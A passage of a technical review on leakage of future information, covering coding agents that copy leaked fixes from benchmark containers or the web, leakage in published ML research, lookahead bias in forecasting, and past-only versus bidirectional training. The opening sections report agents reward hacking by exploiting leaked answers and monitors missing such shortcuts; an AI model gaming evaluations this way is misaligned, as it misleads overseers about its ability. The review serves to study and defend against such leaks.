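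The average gain of 20 points in clean passes probably overstates the difference in ability, because it counts every pass with a shortcut as a failure. The Cursor audit suggests that a model could have solved many of those tasks unaided. The monitor used in training also determines which passes count as clean, so the comparison misses any shortcut that the monitor doesn't detect. Testing both models in closed containers would give a fairer comparison.

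### Removing everything after the base commit

The past-only repair is to start the agent only after deleting every commit made after the base commit. Liu and colleagues remove all the named pointers that lead to later commits, cut the links to outside copies, and then purge anything that is no longer reachable. Xiaomi's later report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes keeping the history up to and including the base commit and removing the rest. This matches the past-only rule exactly, because the agent keeps the history that a programmer would have had on the day of the base commit.

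The clean-up can fail without an error message, because Liu and colleagues allow each step to fail so that a slow one can't stop a rollout. They now confirm afterward that no pointers or outside links remain. With this check, they found that an earlier run had gone through 240 steps without the clean-up. A stricter check would confirm that no later commit remains in storage.

SWE-bench shows why others need such a check too. Its maintainers removed the later history from their containers after a report in 2025 and did more cleaning in early 2026. Jain's copies were older than the first repair and still had the leak. *Claw-SWE-Bench* reports that the code used to build its containers removed the later history from Python projects but left it in projects in other languages. In 2026, Liu and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified was clean but that SWE-bench Pro still contained the fixes.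 The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, had found the same problem when it began to track models on SWE-bench Pro. CAIS repaired its own copy, but its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that this repair may be incomplete and that the containers in the official registry may still contain the later fixes.

Checking what agents do is a second safeguard. Before its final training run, Xiaomi set an agent to search the prepared containers for remaining leaks, cleaned up what it found, and repeated this until the agent found nothing more. Several rounds turned up weaknesses that nobody had noticed in training. During the run, a grader set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed that a rollout depended on a leaked answer. Confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of rollouts, but this figure excludes any hacking the grader failed to recognise.

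### Answers older than the task

Deleting later commits works only if the answer was written later. Some tasks are built the other way round, by damaging or removing code that already worked. Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a project, left the original code in earlier commits. *Hodoscope* (2026), a paper on a tool for spotting unusual behaviour in agents, reports the scores before and after the maintainers collapsed the history:

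| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

The scores are all multiples of 6.25 points, which suggests there were only 16 tasks. That would mean four of the five models each solved two fewer tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 solved about five fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance, and it copied the original code in its rollouts. Zarov and colleagues found a similar fault in SWE-smith, where the bug was an unsaved change and the saved state still held the correct code.

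In these tasks, the answer was written before the base commit. A rule that admits everything up to the base commit therefore lets the answer through, while a rule that admits only what came before the answer would exclude all the history between the two. The builder has to know when the answer was first written, which can't be determined from the task's date.

### What the repair costs

Removing later history makes almost no tasks unusable. Liu and colleagues take the reference repair from the dataset's own records, so grading doesn't depend on the deleted commits. Closing the network rules out a few more tasks, because some projects have tests that contact live websites. Nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified became impossible to grade offline because of such tests. Each had been solvable with a connection but timed out in every rollout without one. Liu and colleagues dropped another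 eight for unrelated defects. They kept all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, but had to let the grader download software packages.

Cursor and CAIS start the agent from a single fresh commit, which is stricter than the past-only rule. This also closes leaks like the one in Commit0, but it removes the older history that an honest agent might use to trace a bug. Both restore the original history for grading, so the tests still run normally. Jain adds that some evaluations are meant to measure how well an agent uses a project's surroundings, and that broad access may be part of the task in those cases.

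Training still works with the history removed and the network closed. Under these restrictions, Liu and colleagues raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 65.0%, and a nine-billion-parameter model's from 56.2% to 65.7%. The starting scores were measured under the same restrictions, so neither gain can come from looking up fixes in the test containers.

### What the repair leaves

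The fix to an old public bug is usually on the web as well as in the repository. After Zarov and colleagues had cleaned the repository histories, an audit found that in 24 of 66 sessions on OpenSWE, the agent had fetched the project's code or the original change from the public site that hosts it. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The two groups may have faced different tasks, but a gap that wide leaves little doubt that the leak was still raising rewards. Many tasks need the network to install software, so Zarov and colleagues couldn't always block it entirely. Instead, they wrote rules for each environment that allow the packages a task needs and block the task's own code.

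Changing the container cannot remove a fix that the model memorized from public code during pretraining. Gui counts such recall as honest because the knowledge is already in the model when the task begins. The knowledge remains available after deployment, but it helps only with bugs that somebody has already fixed. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the same kind of recall explains their model's good record in a betting simulation based on past cricket matches.

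The usual solution is to test on bugs fixed after the model's training data ends. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that keeps collecting new tasks from public repositories, with more than 21,000 in its first release. The collecting has to continue because newer models train on the published fixes. Models can also keep looking for leaked answers after the leak is removed, and Gui found that nearly every model tested did so in containers that held no answer.

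## Surveys and re-analyses: future information in published predictions

The coding agents looked up fixes left in their containers. In published research, the researchers themselves often put later information into a model's input, usually by accident while preparing the data. They then report the inflated score as a finding.

### Counting the affected papers

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews in which researchers looked for errors in their own field's machine-learning papers. All 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call this total a lower bound because fields use different names for the same mistakes, which makes a systematic search difficult.

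They sorted the errors into eight types:

| Problem | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data are not separate | No test set | Scoring a model on its own training data |
| | Joint preparation | Filling gaps in both sets together |
| | Joint choice of inputs | Choosing inputs by how well they predict the test outcomes |
| | Duplicates | The same record in both sets |
| The input contains something it should not | Illegitimate inputs | Using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
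| The test data does not match the claim | Temporal leakage | Testing on data older than the training data |
| | Dependent examples | Images of one patient in both sets |
| | Sampling bias | Leaving out borderline cases of autism |

Later information can enter when researchers prepare training and test data together, use illegitimate inputs or allow temporal leakage. A past-only restriction would not fix sampling bias, such as that of the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals.

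Kapoor and Narayanan also keep a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By May 2024 it had grown to 41 reviews across 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. Only four of the reviews, those on software engineering, IT operations, political science and law, list temporal leakage by name.

### What the counts can and cannot show

The total includes only papers from fields that someone has reviewed, so its rise from 294 to 648 does not show that leakage became more common. A single review of legal prediction, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers, accounts for 44% of the increase.

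The reviews don't establish a general rate of leakage either. Among the twenty that state how many papers they checked, the affected share ranges from 15% of 122 neuroimaging papers to all 17 papers in a review of satellite imaging. Researchers have more reason to review a field if its results look too good, which would make these shares too high for machine learning as a whole. But most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they would miss some leakage, which makes the shares too low. The counts are good evidence that leakage occurs in many fields, but they don't show how much it changes the results.

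Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of individual leaks by running the same analysis with and without each one on up to 2,047 datasets and comparing the AUC scores. Rescaling the training and test data together, a standard textbook example of leakage, raised the AUC by less than 0.005. Using the test data to choose among several models raised it by 0.040. Ignoring time order when splitting the data raised it by an average of 0.023 where the data had a genuine time order, and by almost nothing elsewhere. The 0.023 figure is a rough guide because it comes from 14 datasets. A count of affected papers would not show these differences, because it gives all the errors the same weight.

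Comparing published scores is a less reliable way to measure the effect. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 95.5% in 14 papers with serious leakage and 80.2% in five with little. The direction is plausible, but the two groups may also differ in data and models, and five papers is a small sample.

### Civil war prediction

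To find out whether published conclusions still hold after errors are corrected, Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research on predicting civil wars from facts such as a country's income and form of government. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that included such predictions, tests of them on separate data, and complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leaks. These four, all published in leading journals, were the only ones that claimed complex models, such as random forests, did better than logistic regression.

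Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so each set influenced the values filled in for the other. Two later papers, one by Colaresi and Mahmood and one by Wang, reused the filled-in dataset. A fourth paper used proxies for the outcome as inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's paper, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

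The leaks affected logistic regression too, but the complex models exploited them more because they were more flexible. This distorted the comparison between models, as in Cursor's audit of coding agents.

The re-analysis covers only papers whose authors shared everything, and those authors may be more careful than others. According to Princeton University's list, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers, which suggests that reviews based on text alone miss many. The result doesn't prove that complex models have no advantage. Civil wars are rare, and one of the other papers had only 11 outbreaks in its test data. Its AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, so wide that a modest real difference could go undetected.

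### How preparation brings in the future

Researchers usually clean a series of measurements before training a model on it, and several routine cleaning steps use values from before and after each date. Suppose a satellite measures how much of a lake's area is open water. It records 90% on 10 July, clouds block the view for three days, and on 14 July it records 10% because the lake has drained. Linear interpolation fills the gap with 70%, 50% and 30%. A model that makes a forecast on 11 July would then receive the 70% value, which reflects a drainage that the satellite had not yet recorded. Carrying the last measurement forward gives 90% on all three days and uses only past data.

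Smoothing has the same effect. A centred 12-day average covers about six days on each side of a date, so the value for two days before a drainage already includes several days of data from after it. A trailing average over the past 12 days avoids this, but it responds to a sudden change about six days later. Statistics computed over a whole season leak information from further ahead. If a program rescales each day's temperature by the season's mean, a value in May depends on how warm August was. A past-only version uses the mean of the days so far.

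Hewamalage and colleagues add that decomposition, which separates a series into parts such as a slow trend and a repeating seasonal pattern, can leak future information. The trend is a smoothed version of the series, so if a researcher computes it before splitting the data, the training part can contain information from the test period. They also describe leaks between series. An economic shock may affect every series in a collection, and if some series run to later dates than others, a model can learn about the shock from one and appear to predict it in another.

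Data can also arrive too late to use, like the blood test result described earlier. A model that predicts tomorrow's sales from today's total can't run until midnight. If the staff who rely on it start at nine the next morning, they first see the forecast on the day it covers, not a day ahead.

### Cutting the data first

The general remedy is to discard everything after the prediction date before any joining, averaging or rescaling, the rule already quoted from *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (May 2026). The paper calls its protocol LEAP. To see why the order matters, suppose two students each click on course material ten times a day for the first two weeks of an eight-week course. One then leaves, while the other continues at the same rate. Averaging over the whole course and then using the result for a day-14 prediction gives the two students 2.5 and 10 clicks a day, which reveals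 who left. Cutting the records at day 14 first gives both students an average of 10.

LEAP also records the latest timestamp that each group of features used, and stops the run if any is later than the prediction date. In its developers' test on 32,593 enrolments at Britain's Open University, a random forest predicting who would pass from one week of data had an AUC of 0.715. Deliberately including later records raised the AUC to 0.967, and including later assessments alone raised it to 0.962. With eight weeks of legitimate data, the best model reached 0.860, still below the leaky first-week results.

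These leaks were deliberate, so the experiment shows how large such an error can be but not how often it occurs. The strict version might still contain a small leak, because the records show when students submitted work but not when they received their marks, and the authors assumed that each mark was available on submission.

### Greenland's lakes

Preparing data using only past observations sometimes makes almost no difference. Hossain and Gani (2026), in *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*, studied meltwater lakes on the Greenland ice sheet. By the end of the season, a lake has drained rapidly, drained slowly, frozen over or disappeared under snow. Existing systems classify the lakes from satellite data after the season is over, so they can fairly interpolate across gaps and smooth in both directions. A forecast made in July could not, because these methods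 use later observations.

Hossain and Gani rebuilt the preparation with the past-only replacements described above. They then trained the same classifier on data up to each of 14 dates, with the old preparation and with the new. The data covered 1,000 lakes that experts had labelled, 250 for each outcome. The table gives the percentage of lakes that the classifier got right, averaged over the four outcomes, where guessing would score 25%:

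| Data up to | Past-only preparation | Conventional preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| 1 July | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| 1 September | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| 31 December | 94.9 | 94.4 |

The conventional preparation was never more than 1.3 percentage points ahead, and in mid-May it was 3.4 points behind. Hossain and Gani conclude that interpolation and smoothing did not materially inflate the accuracies published for the older systems. The leak was probably small because they reach only a few days ahead, and a few days seldom determine what happens to a lake. In the student data, by contrast, the later records included marks, which largely determine who passes.

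Location affected the classifier's score more than time did. When Hossain and Gani tested the classifier on a drainage basin it had not been trained on, its score for 1 May fell from 52.4% to 44.5%. The drop reflects both real differences between regions and the loss of information from neighbouring lakes.

The past-only version also showed how early a forecast can be made. It identified rapid drainage reliably by 15 July, three months before a full-season system can run. An existing full-season classifier could not replace it, because its radar component scored 21.0%, worse than guessing, when given data only up to 1 May.

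### Outcomes in a language model's training text

Cutting the input can't remove an outcome that a language model learned in training, as with the recession question described earlier. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about a government loan to Kodak. A model that rates the headline as good news for the share price may have been trained on the next day's reports of the price surge. The paper tests for this by asking the model about the company's shares on a given date, without the headline or any other context. A model that wasn't trained on anything about that date should decline to answer, so a confident answer suggests recall.

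Zarov and colleagues suspected such recall in Avalon-M1's cricket bets, which won 61.8% of the time when a well-calibrated market's odds implied 57.5%. They describe the gap as consistent with hindsight from pretraining. That caution is appropriate because real skill could also produce the gap, as could luck if there were only a hundred or so bets. In a simulation of storm insurance, the team altered the historical storms slightly so that the model could not identify the season. This keeps the task realistic while making memorised outcomes less useful.

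### Searching the web as it was

A forecasting agent can also find the outcome online. A past-only rule that admits only pages dated before the question's cutoff can fail to prevent this, because a page can change while its date in the search index stays the same. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, give the example of a Yahoo Finance page of past share prices. The index gives it an old date, but its table runs up to the day someone opens it. News articles that editors later update with a result cause the same problem.

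Their system therefore passes each search result to a language model, together with the question, the cutoff and the correct answer. This filter removes the result if it reveals the answer or contains any sign of a later date. For a football match on 17 January 2026, it removed a page with the final score and an interview from 19 January. Chai and colleagues compared five models on 61 past questions, with scores out of 100:

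| Model | No web access | Filtered web | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.4 | 35.0 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.8 | 30.9 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 15.1 | 33.1 | 64.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12.1 | 27.1 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 | 22.8 | 47.8 |

The filter lowered scores by 25 to 37 points, about 58% to 69% of the gain from open web access. The low scores without the web suggest that the models had memorized few of these outcomes, so most of the leak probably came through the search results.

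The filter itself may cause some of the drop. Because the filter has the correct answer, it can remove an old article that correctly predicted the outcome, which an honest forecaster could have used. It can also miss a later page that shows no date and does not state the answer. The filtered scores had a correlation of 0.92 with scores on live questions, but the 11 data points came from only five systems.

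### Models trained only on the past

The most thorough remedy is to train the language model only on text from before the prediction date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes ChronoGPT, which is trained first on older text and then on one more year at a time, with a version saved for each year. In *DatedGPT* (2026), Yan, Tang and colleagues instead trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens.

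Such training depends on reliable dates. Yutong Yan and colleagues dated each web page by when a program had copied it. A page copied in 2015 may be much older, but it can't describe events from 2016. Publication dates are riskier because, as *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns, wrong ones could let later text in. In that paper's check, the 1999 version of ChronoGPT failed to name the winner of any of five later US presidential elections. This rules out only an obvious leak, since small models also miss facts from before their cutoff. GPT-2, an older model without a deliberate date limit, got one of four elections from before its cutoff wrong.

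Developers also have to avoid modern examples when they teach a date-limited model to follow instructions. Yan's group had a current language model turn each year's documents into question-and-answer pairs, then used a program to reject any pair containing words that were neither in the source document nor on a list of common function words.

Researchers can also use date-limited models to measure look-ahead. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) does this with 26 yearly versions of ChronoGPT and documents from the US central bank's interest-rate committee. The paper also shows that a model's official cutoff can be too coarse for such tests. The training text of OLMo-2, an open model, officially ends in December 2023, but the committee's documents stop appearing in it in November 2022.

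The DatedGPT models rated 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. When the model from the year before a headline rated it, a rating one standard deviation more favourable predicted a next-day return 0.283% higher. The difference was 0.330% with the 2024 model, which had trained on text from after most of the headlines. The gap may come from text that revealed the outcomes. Yan's group considers it unlikely that the 2024 model was just slightly better, because every version had the same amount of training. ChronoGPT showed no such gap, but it predicted returns poorly in either setting.

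At this size, the date limit seems to reduce general ability only a little. The DatedGPT models averaged 39.4 to 41.8 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 36.6 to 41.1 for five ordinary models of roughly similar size. Much of their lead comes from one instruction-following test. Without that test, the 2024 DatedGPT model averages 42.9 and the best ordinary model, SmolLM-1.7B, averages 45.4. All of these models are weak by current standards, and they score about as well as guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

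The larger drawback is that every cutoff needs its own model. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's A100 chips, and repeating the training of a leading model for every year would be far more expensive. An early cutoff also leaves less text to learn from. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Among the models it tested, Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on nineteenth- and twentieth-century text, was the best at assigning high probability to authentic period answers. But when the models wrote their own answers to knowledge questions, its instruction-tuned version scored 22.6, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of that gap probably comes from size and training effort rather than the date limit, because Qwen2.5 7B, a small model trained on modern text, scored only 25.5.

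## Matched comparisons: what past-only training costs in accuracy and in choice of model

It is hard to tell how much a past-only restriction lowers performance by comparing models that also differ in size and training, such as Talkie-1930 and Gemini. Matched experiments avoid this problem by training models on the same data with the same recipe and changing only what each prediction may depend on. Even then, part of a drop in the score may be only apparent, because the unrestricted model's score relied on a leak that would never be available in use. The rest is a real loss, which occurs because the restriction also bars later context that the model could legitimately have used.

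### Splitting the cost

Suppose a program restores missing words in damaged documents, and a bug leaves each missing word in the training input. The lowest achievable loss depends on what the program receives:

| Input | Loss (bits per missing word) |
|---|---|
| Text on both sides of the gap, plus the missing word | 0 |
| Text on both sides of the gap | 1 |
| Text before the gap only | 3 |

A past-only restriction raises the loss from 0 to 3 bits. One of those bits is apparent cost, because a damaged document never contains the missing word. The other two are real cost, because a damaged document still contains the text after the gap. Fixing the bug would have closed the leak without adding those two bits. If the program instead had to write new text from left to right, the text after the gap would not exist yet, and all 3 bits would be apparent cost.

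In the notation used earlier, let X be the earlier text, L the legitimate later context and Z the leak. The rise in the floor is then

H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, L, Z) = [H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, L)] + [H(Y | X, L) − H(Y | X, L, Z)]

The first bracket is the real cost and the second is the apparent cost. In the Open University data, a forecast made after one week could not have used later records, so the whole drop in AUC from removing them was apparent cost. For a speech recogniser that transcribes finished recordings, the extra errors from hiding later audio are all real cost.

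Neither bracket can be negative, but both concern the lowest achievable loss. A past-only model that is easier to train can end up with a lower loss than an unrestricted one, even though its lowest achievable loss is higher. The actual effect of the restriction therefore has to be measured.

### Why a bidirectional network needs a different task

Removing the mask from an ordinary language model would give it later context, but next-token prediction would then become copying.

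Hiding each word only from its own prediction isn't enough either. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) argue in *BERT* that in a network with several layers, each word could still indirectly "see itself". Suppose the network must predict "for" in "thank you for listening" from the other three words. In the first layer, the position of "listening" reads "for". In the second layer, the position of "for" reads the position of "listening", and so receives information about the word the network must predict. A past-only mask prevents this at any depth because information can move only from earlier positions to later ones.

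BERT instead removes the target from the input, a method called masked language modelling. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and computes the loss only on those. It replaces most of them with a mask symbol, so no layer contains the hidden words and every position can safely attend to every other.

The mask symbol never appears when the model is used, which creates a new gap between training and use. To narrow it, the program uses the symbol for only 80% of the chosen tokens, replaces 10% with random words and leaves 10% unchanged. The unchanged words are a small, deliberate leak, but they do little harm because an ordinary word at a scored position is the right answer only about half the time, so copying it would often fail. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) notes that the share of original words has to stay small, or the objective becomes trivial.

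XLNet avoids the mask symbol by changing the order of prediction. A text of T tokens can be predicted in T! orders, and XLNet samples one of them at a time during training. For "thank you for listening", the order might be "listening", "thank", "for", "you". The model then predicts "for" from "thank" and "listening", and "you" from the other three words. The words keep their true positions in the sentence. Each prediction uses only earlier tokens, as in an ordinary language model, but "earlier" means earlier in the sampled order.

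This creates a conflict inside a standard transformer, which keeps one internal state per position. When the model predicts "for", the state at that position must not contain "for". When it goes on to predict "you", the same state must contain it. XLNet therefore keeps two states at each position:

| State | Contains | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The position, and the words earlier in the order | Predicting the word at that position |
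| Content | The same, plus the word itself | Context for words later in the order |

The query state and the content state are both updated by attention to the content states of words earlier in the order, but only the content state also attends to the word at its own position. After pretraining, the developer can drop the query states and use the network as a normal transformer.

Yang and colleagues found that training on so many token orders converged slowly, so they trained the model to predict only the last tokens in each order, which have the most context. XLNet outperformed BERT on 20 tasks in comparable settings. It also included improvements from an earlier model, Transformer-XL, so the new objective may not explain the whole gain.

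### BERT's own comparison

Devlin and colleagues also trained a left-to-right version of their 110-million-parameter model on the same 3.3 billion words. They then fine-tuned both versions, meaning that they trained them further on each task:

| Task | Masked training | Left-to-right training |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| SST-2 (whether a review is positive) | 92.6 | 92.1 |
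| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| SQuAD (finding the answer in a passage) | 87.9 | 77.8 |

The left-to-right model loses accuracy on SQuAD because it has to evaluate each word of the passage as a possible answer without access to the words after it, even though the whole passage is available. When Devlin and colleagues added a small untrained network that reads in both directions, the SQuAD score rose to 84.9, leaving a gap of about three points. Most of the original gap therefore came from missing context during the task itself. The same addition lowered the MRPC score to 75.7.

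### Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

Researchers now usually call the bidirectional, masked type an encoder and the past-only type a decoder. For years, comparisons between them used models with different data and training recipes. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained Ettin, a set of matched pairs at six sizes. The two models in each pair differ only in attention and training objective. Most pairs were trained on about two trillion tokens, and the largest on a third of that.

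The table gives accuracy on MNLI, a retrieval score for finding relevant passages (MS MARCO), and the average over ten generative tasks:

| Parameters | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | Retrieval, encoder | Retrieval, decoder | Generative, encoder | Generative, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
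| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

On MNLI and retrieval, where the model can see the whole text when it is used, the past-only decoders scored two to four points lower than the encoders. That gap is substantial in terms of model size, since the 400-million-parameter encoder beat the billion-parameter decoder on both tasks. The decoders led on the generative tasks, and their lead grew from 1.3 points to 8.3.

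The decoders had the higher generative average, but they did not lead on every task. At 400 million parameters, the encoder did better on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions (35.6 against 33.6). The decoders' lead came from tasks such as TriviaQA, where the largest decoder scored 29.3 and the matching encoder 7.6. Part of the encoders' deficit may come from the improvised way they generate text, which is to repeatedly fill in the first of three mask symbols at the end of the text.

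Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, ran a broader comparison on less data. They trained 38 models on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with some runs continuing beyond that, and fine-tuned them on 12 datasets. These are the average scores for models that had a single kind of pretraining, with 40% of tokens masked in the masked runs:

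| Task | 210 million, masked | 210 million, past-only | 1 billion, masked | 1 billion, past-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | 84.9 | 82.8 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Labelling names in a text | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 49.4 | 39.3 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.8 | 72.8 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

Past-only training did not reduce accuracy in labelling names, which depends less on wide context. One dataset, ReCoRD, exaggerates the 26-point gap in finding answers. On it, the large past-only model scored 4.9 and the masked one 56.0. A score as low as 4.9 seems to reflect a failure to learn the task during fine-tuning more than the loss of context. Without ReCoRD, the gap is about 13 points.

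On MNLI alone, the billion-parameter models in this experiment differed by 12.5 points, compared with 1.9 in Ettin. One likely reason is that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned every model with attention in both directions. The past-only models had at most 1,000 steps to adapt to a kind of attention they had never used. Devlin and colleagues kept their left-to-right model left-to-right during fine-tuning because switching to attention in both directions made it worse. The larger gaps therefore probably reflect the switch as well as what the past-only models failed to learn in pretraining.

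### Past-only first, masked later

Past-only models learned faster at the start. After 5,000 steps, or about 12 billion tokens, the 610-million-parameter past-only model averaged 78.6 on classification, compared with 72.5 for the masked model. By step 10,000 the masked model was slightly ahead, and by step 40,000 it led 86.4 to 83.5. Past-only models were also less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning.

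Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues therefore tried the two objectives in sequence. With the total number of steps fixed, spending the first quarter on past-only training and the rest on masked training gave better results than masked training alone. They also gave fully trained models of both kinds 22,000 more steps each of masked training. The model that had started as past-only then did better on classification and labelling, and about as well on the other two kinds of task.

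Weller and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They continued training their decoders with a masked objective for 50 billion tokens. At 400 million parameters, the converted model scored 87.6 on MNLI, against 91.3 for the model trained as an encoder throughout. Retrieval improved more, reaching 41.4 against the encoder's 42.2. They suggest that the other group's result came from its small training budget, under which the past-only model still benefits from learning faster at the start.

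The share of masked training may matter as much. It was about a third of all steps in the continued runs by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, but about 2% of the tokens in Ettin's converted models, except the largest. The two results are compatible if a past-only start is useful but needs more masked training afterward than Ettin's brief conversions provided. Ettin's ratio is closer to the one developers use when they adapt a large existing language model for search.

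### Diffusion and autoregressive models at fixed compute

Researchers can test whether a past-only order is the best way to learn to generate text by using masked diffusion models rather than encoders, which generate text poorly. Training a masked diffusion model involves hiding a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and having the model predict them using the visible tokens on either side.

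An often-quoted estimate was that diffusion language models need about 16 times as much computation as autoregressive ones to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) retested this estimate in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, using about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. They trained models of several sizes at each of five compute budgets and estimated the lowest loss achievable at each budget. They then calculated how much computation an autoregressive model would need to match the diffusion model's loss at the largest budget, 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

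Diffusion needed 17.8 times as much when scored in the old way. The old score is only an upper bound on the loss, and it averages over random prediction orders that the model never uses. In practice, a diffusion model usually fills in the token it is most confident about first. Scoring the same models in that order lowered the multiple to 12.8, so nearly a third of the gap came from how the models were scored.

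The rest shrank with block diffusion, in which the model finishes one block of text before starting the next but fills in the tokens within a block in any order. Wang and colleagues tried this with a single network and with a cheaper design that divides the layers between finished text and the current block:

| Tokens filled in together | Compute multiple, single network | Compute multiple, divided network |
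|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 12.8 | – |
| 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The closer the model came to a past-only order, the less computation it needed. At the largest compute budget, the fitted curves give losses of about 2.38 nats per token for the autoregressive model, 2.54 for divided diffusion with blocks of four, and 2.78 for diffusion over the whole text. Training a text generator with the past-only restriction therefore gives a lower loss for the same compute.

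Autoregressive models still generate text more slowly than diffusion models can, because they must run once for every token. Wang and colleagues cite open diffusion models that are about 2.5 times as fast at similar accuracy, and commercial ones reported to be up to ten times as fast.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of diffusion model with autoregressive models at up to 1.7 billion parameters. One kind, Duo, corrupts text with random words instead of mask symbols, which lets it revise a word more than once. Duo had a worse loss than the autoregressive model but did better on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, after both were fine-tuned. The autoregressive model produced the best text samples, but diffusion models produced better text at high generation speeds.

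### Diffusion and autoregressive models at fixed data

The comparison changes when text is scarce and the model has to reread it. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 or 100 million different tokens, for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens, the results were:

| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
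|---|---|---|
| Validation loss after one pass, at the recommended model size | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Best validation loss | 3.71 | 3.55 |
| Passes needed for the best loss | 50 | 500 |

The autoregressive models began to overfit, so their loss on new text rose with further training. The diffusion models were still improving when training stopped. When trained on 500 million tokens, the best diffusion model beat the best autoregressive one on seven of nine benchmarks, including LAMBADA (22.3% against 15.1%), which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

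A smaller experiment shows the same pattern. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind on 50 million tokens of simple stories for 20,000 steps. The autoregressive model was overfitting by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end. The diffusion model's stories were more varied but sometimes ungrammatical.

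Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the advantage to the many orders in which a diffusion model learns to predict the same text. To test this, they trained autoregressive models on the usual order plus random ones, much as XLNet does. With 16 orders, the loss after 100 passes came close to that of diffusion. Hiding some of the earlier tokens from an ordinary autoregressive model didn't help.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, found that it did. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over three billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on six benchmarks:

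| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive, with random input tokens hidden | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, with stronger weight decay | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, with dropout | 51.3% |

Weight decay keeps the model's weights small, and dropout switches off random internal values during training. Both are standard protections against overfitting. The second row is the most informative because that model never used later tokens and still matched diffusion. The benefit seems to come from the noise in the input rather than from the later context.

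The two groups disagree about hidden tokens, possibly because Gao and colleagues varied their share from text to text, as diffusion does, and had at least thirty times as much text. Their main comparison has no diffusion model with dropout, so it doesn't establish that autoregressive models would perform better if both were tuned equally well. It does show that past-only models can avoid much of their disadvantage on repeated data without giving up the restriction.

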